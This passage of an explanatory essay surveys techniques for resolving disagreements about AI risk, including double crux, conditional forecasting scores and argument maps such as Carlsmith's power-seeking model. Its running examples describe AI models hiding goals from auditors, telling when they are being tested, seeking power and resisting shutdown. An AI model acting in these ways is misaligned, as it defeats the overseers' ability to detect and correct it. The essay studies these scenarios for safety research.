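Paraphrasing helps because people often talk past each other without noticing. The listener says what they think the speaker means, and the speaker corrects it until nothing important is missing. If Alice paraphrases Bob as saying that audits are useless, he can reply that they work well on models that aren't hiding anything, and she avoids arguing against a position he doesn't hold.

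A stricter exercise is the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. A person answers questions as a supporter of the opposing view would, and real supporters try to tell the imitation from the genuine answers. Alice would pass if other sceptics couldn't distinguish her case against audits from Bob's. Ngo's proposal that people immerse themselves in Yudkowsky's worldview has a similar aim. But someone could pass by reproducing all of Bob's arguments without knowing which ones would change his mind if they were refuted, so the test can complement the search for cruxes but not replace it.

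### Beliefs with no single crux

In *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) argued that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. He thought people usually hold beliefs on such topics for many reasons, so losing any one of them makes only a modest difference. Even when one person has a crux, the other may not share it. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman about the quality of MIRI's research. He expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but thought Shulman might lose and still have good reasons for a favourable view.

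Lewis also doubted that the claims people call cruxes really are cruxes. If Alice would reject her main claim whenever the crux is false, then her credence in the main claim can't be higher than her credence in the crux:

P(main claim) ≤ P(crux)

Alice's credence in her main claim is 80%. If she is only 60% sure that auditors can find goals inside a model, either her numbers are inconsistent or she has other reasons for trusting audits. Lewis offered five-to-one odds that people who know the technique would show a similar mismatch in their credences in more than a quarter of cases, because they had found strong considerations rather than cruxes.

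Tyre replies that double cruxes turn up even when people expect their beliefs to rest on many small considerations. Suppose 50 considerations bear on a question, and most of them point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. If the considerations were independent and each was equally likely to seem to favour either side, only about one person in 150 would find 35 or more pointing the same way. Tyre concludes that some deeper belief probably explains the pattern, and that this belief is the crux.

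This is a good argument that strong disagreements tend to have a common source, but that source may not be testable. Ngo and Yudkowsky's difference over abstractions looks like the kind of belief Tyre describes, and finding it did not bring them much closer to agreement.

Some cruxes work only in combination. If Alice also expected the company's other models to report one that was hiding something, she would give up her main claim only if both this reporting and the auditors' tools failed. Tyre says such cases are common. CFAR advises people who have, say, eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, to say so and carry on.

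Lewis preferred the way he had seen very good philosophers argue. Each person gives their strongest considerations, they first discuss the ones most likely to shift somebody's credence, and they move on when a topic stops being productive. Tyre sometimes does something similar, having people write down all the key considerations and discuss each in turn, with a facilitator to stop them from jumping between topics. The two disagree more about how often a conversation will come down to one claim than about how to run it.

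### Intuitions and endless cruxes

Bob might not be able to say why he distrusts audits. Perhaps he has seen many tests fail and feels that this one will too. Tyre thinks there is almost always a way to draw out such an intuition, and the simplest is to test it on many examples. A facilitator could ask Bob about a smaller model, then a longer audit, then a goal the auditors already suspect, and note where his answer changes. *Training regime day 9: double crux* suggests that one person explain their model of the situation one level at a time, while the other looks for parts they disagree with and checks whether those parts affect the conclusion. This can bring out assumptions that people don't list because they think everyone shares them.

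Some cruxes merely restate the dispute. In a session Tyre ran, two people disagreed about whether advertising is bad on balance, and their double crux was how bad its bad effects are. A commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* pointed out that a claim can also pass the test without being anyone's reason for the belief. Suppose Alice trusts audits, and concluded that the company's last model was safe because it passed one. If she learned that the model had been hiding a goal, she would lose confidence in audits, but she wouldn't know which of her reasons for trusting them was wrong.

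Other cruxes lead to deeper disagreements that nobody can settle. If the auditors caught all ten models in Alice and Bob's test, Bob might find that he still wasn't convinced, because a much more capable model could hide its goals better. The next crux would be whether results from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which Leike and MIRI also disagree about. Alice and Bob would understand each other better, but they would have run out of experiments they could do in time.

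Tyre says double crux works best when two people have strong intuitions about a real decision they must make together. Alice and Bob are in that position, because their company has to decide what to do with its next model. Researchers at different organisations who disagree about superintelligence mostly have no joint decision to make, so each can go on with their own work.

### Social pressure

A person learning double crux from a teacher they admire may want it to work, and may persuade themselves that some claim is their crux when it isn't. A CFAR teacher presented with this scenario agreed that it was plausible. Pressure can also make people hide real cruxes. Tyre notes that in public, saying that one claim would change your mind about another can sound to a casual listener like an endorsement of it. A safety researcher who admits that a certain result would make them trust audits may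 worry about being quoted without the condition.

Employers can add to the pressure. If Alice's job is to run audits, she has a motive not to notice what would make her give up on them. Tyre says incentives strongly influence what people believe, and that this makes him less optimistic about techniques like this.

### Evidence that it works

Sabien labels the method "preliminary/tentative" and says it "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR has offered some evidence, mostly from its own workshops. In one set of feedback forms, 124 participants described a conversation of about 20 minutes in which they had tried the technique, and 49% said they had found a double crux. Those who did rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.6 for everyone else. The difference is small, and people who found a double crux may have had an easier disagreement.

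The 49% is probably too high. In another discussion, a CFAR teacher estimated that people have a single dominant crux for perhaps a third of their beliefs, and agreed that a genuine double crux turns up in around 5% of disagreements. But Tyre calls double cruxes common. People with long experience of the technique differ widely about how common double cruxes are, possibly because they have different standards for what counts as a crux.

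An informal comparison at one workshop is the closest thing to a controlled test in CFAR's accounts. Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien discussed with the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. According to Sabien, the double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But nobody had told Sabien's group to turn their disagreements into specific predictions. Tyre attributes about 60% of the technique's power to being specific, so the lack of that instruction could alone account for much of the difference.

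Reports of individual conversations are mixed. In *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"*, Sarah Constantin (2017) described a public double crux with John Salvatier and judged the technique much better than a debate. Lewis read the same account and struggled to find a double crux in it. Tyre has seen the technique resolve disagreements completely, mostly between CFAR staff members who knew it well. Someone who watched several hour-long double cruxes on AI safety thought they made no more progress than ordinary discussions. An advocate replied that the technique isn't designed for an audience, and that one sign that people are really using it is that they ask themselves what would change their minds.

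None of this evidence measures whether people end up with more accurate beliefs. Lewis worried that two people could agree on a crux that experts consider minor, settle it, and become more confident in a wrong conclusion. A reader of CFAR's handbook saw something like this when several people who practised double crux discussed whether a surgeon was operating correctly. None of them knew any medicine, and they searched their existing beliefs for cruxes instead of consulting a textbook.

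## Measuring how much a crux matters

Lewis complained that many claims people call cruxes are only strong considerations. Conditional forecasts can show how strong they are. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, so forecasters have to state how much the answer would change their view.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* uses such forecasts to build two scores, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues developed for a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects the answer to a question to change their belief about the main question. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much, on average, the answer should narrow the gap between two people's beliefs.

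### Three forecasts and a fourth that follows

Call the main event U and the crux event C, and write ¬C for the case where C does not happen. In the invented example below, U is a catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. C is auditors finding, by 2030, that a widely used AI model has been hiding a goal from its developers. Each person gives three probabilities:

- P(U), their present credence in the catastrophe
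- P(C), their credence in the crux event
- P(U|C), their credence in the catastrophe if the crux event happens

The fourth probability, P(U|¬C), follows from these. A person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U|¬C)

One sceptic in the 2023 study realised that their forecast broke this rule. They thought there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they immediately raised it tenfold.

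Rearranging the equation gives the missing forecast:

P(U|¬C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Suppose a concerned researcher assigns a 20% probability to the catastrophe, 30% to the crux event, and 35% to the catastrophe if the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, the researcher's probability of catastrophe must fall to (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.35) / 0.70, or 13.6%. A sceptic puts the same three probabilities at 0.1%, 5% and 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the sceptic's probability of catastrophe must fall to (0.001 − 0.05 × 0.01) / 0.95, or about 0.05%.

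The equation also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who gives a claim a 0.1% probability can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%. Small expected updates may therefore reflect a low starting probability rather than stubbornness.

In the 2023 study, the researchers asked only for the three forecasts and calculated the fourth. This saves effort, but any error in the three answers carries over to the fourth. If the sceptic had said 1.9% instead of 1%, the calculated figure would have been ten times smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a code package for computing the scores, has a separate function for people who give all four.

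### Value of information

VOI is the average distance between a person's present credence and the credence they would hold after learning the answer:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × KL(P(U|¬C) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

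where p is the later credence and q the present one. Base-10 logarithms reproduce the Institute's worked figures. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, and VOI is the improvement in that score that a person expects from knowing whether C happens.

The concerned researcher's VOI is 0.0122 and the sceptic's is 0.00036, about 34 times smaller. But the sceptic also has much less to learn, because they are already almost certain that there will be no catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore divide VOI by the most a person could gain from any question, which is what they would gain from an oracle that told them whether U will happen:

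maximum VOI = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

The maximum is 0.217 for the researcher and 0.0034 for the sceptic. The crux therefore provides 5.6% of what the researcher could learn and 10.5% of what the sceptic could, so by this measure it matters more to the sceptic.

The two versions of the score can produce opposite rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the KL term is almost nine times as big for the larger change, and the smaller change scores higher only when that term is divided by the maximum.

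A VOI of zero means that the claim is not a crux for that person. In the study data in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, one sceptic put the probability of extinction from AI at 3%, and gave the same 3% on the condition that AI played a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and that a security breach killed or injured at least a hundred people. An event can also have a low VOI because it is very unlikely, even if it would alarm everyone. A claim can therefore pass the double crux test, which requires only that someone would change their mind, and still have a low VOI.

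### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative for two people without bringing them closer together. In the example, the answer could narrow or widen the gap between them:

| | Now | If C happens | If C does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned researcher | 20% | 35% | 13.6% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 34 | 13.5 |

If auditors find the hidden goal, both people become more worried, but the researcher's credence rises by 15 points and the sceptic's by less than one. The gap between them narrows only if the auditors don't find it, and then mostly because the researcher becomes less worried.

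The expected gap depends on whose probability for C one uses. It is 19.7 points with the researcher's 30%, almost the same as now, and 14.5 with the sceptic's 5%. Each of them expects their own credence to stay the same on average, and so expects any narrowing to come from the other person.

If two people agree on the probability of C, neither can expect the gap between their credences to narrow when they learn whether C is true. Each person's expected credence after learning the answer equals their current credence, so the expected gap is at least as large as the current one. Answering a question can be expected to bring two people's views closer only if they disagree about the answer, which is also part of the definition of a double crux.

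To calculate VOD, call the two people a and b, and write P with their letter for their probabilities. The disagreement between two credences p and q is

D(p, q) = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

This adds what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's credence, if the other were right. VOD is the present disagreement minus the expected later one:

VOD = D(Pa(U), Pb(U)) − [w × D(Pa(U|C), Pb(U|C)) + (1 − w) × D(Pa(U|¬C), Pb(U|¬C))]

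The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. Its odds are the geometric mean of theirs:

w / (1 − w) = √[ Pa(C)/(1 − Pa(C)) × Pb(C)/(1 − Pb(C)) ]

In the example, w is about 13%, which gives an expected gap of 16.2 points. On the logarithmic scale, the disagreement is 0.48 now, 0.59 if C happens and 0.33 if it does not. VOD is therefore about 0.11, or 23% of the current disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux.

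That 23% is easy to misread because neither person believes the 13% it depends on. The 23% would be 14% with the researcher's probability for C and 27% with the sceptic's.

### Conditional trees

A single question rarely accounts for much of a dispute, so researchers may want to combine several. A conditional tree does this by arranging events in order and branching on whether each one happens. Each path ends in a new probability for the main outcome.

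*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether building such trees helps people find better questions. The study used interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The main question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

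In interviews of about an hour, each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate, usually by raising it. They did this for successive dates, by default 2030, 2050 and 2070, with each event building on the one before. The researchers offered $1,000 for the best questions and turned the answers into 75 questions with explicit criteria for answering yes or no.

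Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of AI risk, then spent about a minute on each question. McCaslin and colleagues used these answers, along with rankings by people who knew the experts' views well, to choose most of the questions for a slower survey. In that survey, the superforecasters spent around 20 minutes on each question, and 11 concerned experts answered random subsets of the questions. On average, the experts gave extinction a 17% probability and the superforecasters gave it 0.25%.

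These questions had some of the highest scores, given as an average percentage of the maximum VOI:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
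| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts learned most from questions about alignment. In the 2023 study, each side's most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people that side already trusted would change their minds.

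The experts' best questions also resolve late. Their questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.6% for those resolving by 2030. Those later answers would come too late for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

McCaslin and colleagues also had superforecasters rate popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Selection explains part of this advantage, since the same superforecasters had helped filter the interview questions, and nobody had chosen the popular ones for their VOI. Still, some popular questions were almost uninformative to the superforecasters, such as whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess. Ten of the study's questions are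 now open to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

### Overlapping cruxes

Researchers can't simply add up the scores of several cruxes, because the events may be related. An AI that kills a million people has probably also shown signs of seeking power, so someone who already knows about the deaths learns less from hearing about those signs.

McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions: the first three in the table, and whether experts would judge an extinction-level pathogen feasible and cheap to make. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its present level if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

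Multiplying the average increases for the four separate questions would have given a factor of about 1,400 and a probability of extinction above 100%. The two calculations average people's answers differently, but a probability above 100% is impossible. The researchers in the 2023 study did not ask about combinations, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement its cruxes would explain together.

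Each added question doubles the work, from 16 combinations for four questions to 1,024 for ten. The exercise may also change the views it is supposed to measure. Two superforecasters had raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold in the months since the main survey, either because of events in that time or because they had thought through the scenarios.

### Unstable answers and vague questions

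People are bad at distinguishing between very small probabilities, and VOI is sensitive to them. The 2030 question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life scored 3.6% mainly because of one superforecaster. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. With those answers, the question scored 25% of their maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. With the same person's answers from the quick survey two months earlier, it had scored 1.8%.

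Other scores changed as well. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the quick and slow scores was only 0.03. A question about AI revenue went from having no value for anyone to ranking second. The longer-range scores were much more stable, correlating at 0.99, although one person's extreme answers dominated the top question's score in both rounds. Among the superforecasters, no two questions' average scores differed by a statistically significant amount. The scores can help researchers choose questions to discuss, but the samples are too small to rank the questions precisely.

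Vague criteria can also lead two people to give conditional forecasts about different events. In the 2023 study, one participant called a forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so heavily on who would judge the result. Rosenberg and colleagues note that if a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something that barely meets the criteria. They would then seem to disagree about what the same event implies, although they are picturing different events.

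Forecasters can interpret even precise criteria differently. When experts imagined a world in 2070 without an AI that was both capable and aligned, their estimates of extinction rose by half on average. The superforecasters' estimates fell by about a fifth, perhaps because they pictured a world with no highly capable AI at all.

A conditional forecast also does not show what causes what. If new AI regulation passed, someone might raise their estimate of catastrophe, because governments would probably pass it only after something alarming had happened. They could still think that the regulation itself makes people safer. So Alice and Bob could agree on every conditional forecast about audits and still disagree about whether to require them.

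Finally, people may not update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this by going back to forecasters as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

### AI forecasters

Getting these forecasts from people takes a lot of work. The experts in the conditional trees study were happy to suggest questions but much less keen to estimate probabilities for them. AI systems could estimate probabilities for thousands of branches with little human effort, if they were good at it.

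*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by late 2026 AI forecasters matched or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but not on conditional ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional was. Researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person, and were working on a benchmark to find out.

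Researchers hope to use Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can separate causes from mere signals. Unlike with AI policy, they can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, then compare the decision's true effect with the forecast.

A good AI forecaster could give two people a shared outside estimate of P(C) instead of a compromise that neither believes. But many cruxes concern AI progress, and Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous math problems) by the end of the year. An AI forecaster also can't supply a researcher's own P(U|C), because VOI depends on what would change that researcher's mind.

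## Argument maps and probability models

Conditional forecasts measure how much one claim matters, but most positions on AI risk rest on many interrelated claims. An argument map is a diagram or model that shows how premises support or undermine a conclusion. Alignment researchers have drawn these maps by hand and built software that calculates probabilities from them. More recently, language models have extracted maps from interviews.

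### Building a map

The mapper first extracts the claims from a text or conversation and writes each as a sentence that someone could accept or reject. The next steps are to link each claim to whatever it supports or counts against, and to mark the claims that people dispute. Probabilities are optional. Alice and Bob, who disagreed about audits, might draw this map:

- Conclusion: auditors would catch a model that was hiding a goal (disputed)
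  - Support A: they can find the goal in the model's internal activity (disputed)
    - Support: their tools have found goals that researchers planted (agreed)
    - Objection: a goal that nobody planted might look different (disputed)
  - Support B: the model would fail to recognise some tests and give itself away (disputed)
    - Objection: a model that hides its goals can nearly always tell when it is in a test (disputed)

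The map has to show whether the conclusion needs both A and B or only one of them. Here, either is enough. Suppose Alice gives A a 75% probability, and B a 20% probability if A fails. Her credence in the conclusion is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 80%. Bob's corresponding figures are 20% and 6%, so his credence is about 25%.

They can now swap numbers to see which claim accounts for most of their disagreement. If Alice adopts Bob's figure for A, her answer falls from 80% to 36%, which is most of the way to his. If she adopts his figure for B instead, it falls only to 76.5%. Since A makes the larger difference, they should talk about the tools.

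### Two maps of the alignment debate

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) presents a diagram of important and controversial hypotheses to help researchers identify their disagreements. These include whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent with goals, whether current machine learning methods can reach human-level ability, and whether capabilities will jump suddenly. Arrows show which hypotheses favour or count against particular arguments, research approaches and disaster scenarios, but the diagram has no probabilities.

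Cottier and Shah left a lot out of their diagram, including AGI timelines, deliberate misuse and whether AI developers will be careful. They chose the scope partly by what interested them and partly by what seemed important. To limit clutter, they also left out links they considered weak, so a missing arrow can mean either that two claims are unrelated or that there was no room for the link. When one reader asked why an arrow pointed to one box and not another, the reply, a few months after publication, was that nobody had written down the reason in detail and that a different arrow had not fitted the "clutter budget". In 2021 another reader, who had started to rebuild the diagram as a probability model, asked whether the diagram still matched anyone's views.

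The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) extended this diagram. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), draws on a literature review and discussions with experts, and presents software that can take probability estimates. Separate parts of the model cover the routes to highly capable AI, the speed of takeoff, the risk that training produces a system with goals of its own, and the effects of different safety research programmes. In principle, a user could change an estimate about takeoff and see how the estimated risk changes.

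*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the series of posts that introduced the project, calls the model preliminary. The team built it in Analytica, a commercial program whose free version can edit only small models, so most outsiders could view the full model but not change it. The model also took a great deal of manual work, which a later project, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, aimed to reduce.

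### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a much simpler model in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It has a single chain of premises, each with a probability. If all the premises are true, AI systems that seek power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically have.

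Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
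| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but his note about the change gives only the new total, not which premises he had reconsidered. He had warned that his original central estimate was unstable, moving between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Using low and high guesses for every premise gave totals from about 1% to 40%.

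Someone who now considers the first premise certain can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. But the later figures may need to change too. When Carlsmith assigned 40% to alignment difficulty, he took into account that researchers might have 50 years to make progress, and they would have far less time if the systems arrived this decade.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report and published probabilities from twelve reviewers. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine of them gave a figure for every premise:

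| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
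| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

David Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because he gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises, his total would be 32,000 times larger. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that people could lose power permanently.

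The same two premises explain much of the spread among the other eight reviewers. The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about 108 times the product of Ben Garfinkel's. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5 to that gap, disempowerment 3.2, timelines 2.6, and the other three premises together 2.6. Across all eight reviewers, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about a quarter of the variation in the products on a logarithmic scale, and timelines account for a fifth. Incentives account for almost none, so these reviewers could skip that premise in a discussion.

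People who disagree about the individual premises can also reach similar totals, and a survey of only the probability of catastrophe would record them as agreeing. The philosopher David Wallace, who did not give a figure for the last premise, reached the same 2% as the anonymous engineer. Wallace gave a 10% chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 95% chance of high-impact failures if the earlier premises held. The engineer's figures were 90% and 10%.

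The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that their final median for the overall risk was 1%, although they were more pessimistic than he had been about the first three premises. They put the probability that alignment would be difficult at 58%, against his 40%. Their estimates for the remaining premises, each conditional on the premises before it, were 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. They seem to have thought that alignment would probably be hard but that people would contain the damage.

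Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust them on questions about the distant future. He also regarded the last premise as largely philosophical. He suspected that the disagreement was more about how to weigh the considerations than about which ones were relevant. An argument map lists considerations well, but people who read the whole list can still weigh them differently.

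### The multiple-stage objection

Critics object that splitting an argument into many premises biases the answer downwards. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and both Kokotajlo and Soares raised it against Carlsmith's report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and identified three ways the bias could arise.

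People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so treat related premises as independent. Suppose alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment all depend on whether AI developers and governments are competent, which is a coin flip. If they are competent, each premise has a 10% chance of being true, and if they are not, each has a 90% chance. Considered separately, each premise is 50% likely, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three are true is almost three times higher:

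0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each is conditioned on the earlier premises being true. A forecaster who did this would give the first premise 50%, the second 82% and the third 89%, because each one that turns out true is evidence of incompetence. Those figures also multiply to 36.5%.

People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. If ten premises should each get 99%, multiplying them gives the conclusion about 90%. A forecaster who never goes above 95% will give it about 60% at most, and adding more premises will lower that further.

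Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For instance, developers might deploy a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. If there were a 5% chance of catastrophe when at least one of the six premises is false, Carlsmith's estimate would nearly double, to 9.9%. He accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound, though he would add only a percentage point or two for other power-seeking scenarios.

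Carlsmith replies that people who estimate the conclusion directly can be biased too, because a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original answer. This is weak evidence against the bias, since he already knew the original answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also says the exercise probably doesn't do much to remove the bias.

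The superforecasters provide a more independent check. Multiplying their median for each premise gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their median for the overall risk, which is what the objection predicts. But the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. For the nine reviewers in the table, the product of the medians is 9.6%, which is higher than their median overall estimate of 3.5%. A proper test would compare each person's product with their own direct estimate. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, and he put the overall risk at 65%, but he had other reasons for the higher figure, including some deference to people more pessimistic than he was.

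Soares's deeper objection was that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If people needed to succeed at four things, each with a 65% chance given success at the others, they would survive only 18% of the time. Eli Lifland similarly complained that the report focuses on how to avoid catastrophe when it should focus on how to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. Carlsmith wrote versions of his argument that conclude people will be fine, but they only negate each premise, so they don't answer this objection. Someone who listed the steps to catastrophe and the steps to safety, then estimated the probability of each outcome from its list, would probably find that the two probabilities didn't add up to 100%. The discrepancy would show how much each estimate depended on the way the question was divided.

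### Whether maps improve reasoning

The reviews show that a map can locate a disagreement, but not that people reason better with one. Cottier and Shah expected their diagram to reduce confusion but did not test whether it did. Carlsmith's reviewers all worked from the same report, so there was no comparison group.

A controlled test would give some experts an argument map and others the same arguments in prose, then compare how accurately each group identifies why two opponents disagree. Teachers also use argument maps in critical-thinking courses and can compare students' test scores. But higher scores among students learning to follow an argument would be only indirect evidence about experts who already know the arguments and weigh them differently.

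### Extracting arguments with language models

Koçak and colleagues used language models to map podcast guests' arguments about AI risk, and traced the guests' disagreements mostly to causal claims and forecasts. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, worked on each interview separately. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their results with the source and produced the final version. The models first summarised what a guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then listed the guest's conclusions, found the premises behind each one, labelled them by type and linked them into chains. An ordinary program checked that the chains were well formed and sent faulty ones back for repair.

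About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. The models supplied these premises by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. For example, Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to keeping very complex software free of bugs for a century, and the models added the premise that nobody has ever done this. This assumption of coherence helps complete an argument, but it can also make a careless argument look better than it was.

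The models then compared speakers in pairs and found seven conflicts between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Three were root disagreements. The other four, including one over whether a better AI is automatically safer, depended on whether capability will arrive gradually.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction on 30 summaries, making their own maps before judging the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they found arguments that the models had missed. They repeated the check on new output in June 2026 and fully accepted 196 of 200 chains. The other four had minor problems, and neither student found anything invented.

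This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into a map, although the second check used the same 30 summaries as the first. The students did not check whether the summaries were faithful to the interviews, or whether the models had correctly identified the conflicts between speakers. For the conflicts, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other, though models can also agree because they make the same mistake. On existential risk, the first two models found the same conflict 74% of the time and placed it at exactly the same point in the argument 60% of the time.

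The maps don't show how confident speakers are in their premises, whether the premises are true, or what two people would concede if they talked. The scheme also has no separate category for disputes about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, dismissed arguments for existential risk because they make no testable predictions. When the models produced labels outside the scheme, the researchers classified such disputes as evaluations. Leike and MIRI's disagreement about whether audits reveal anything about a superintelligence could therefore look like a clash of values.

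### Lessons from risk modelling

Researchers who build quantitative models of AI risk have run into many of the same problems. For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and their own later analysis. The paper focuses on AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, along with some scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

Most current models treat the steps of a scenario as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection. In a chain where every step must succeed, ignoring such links makes the estimate too low, which is the problem raised in the multiple-stage objection. But modelling the links takes a lot of work. Five uncertain quantities have 10 pairs that might be related, Carlsmith's six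 premises have 15, and ten quantities have 45. Estimating all those relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes.

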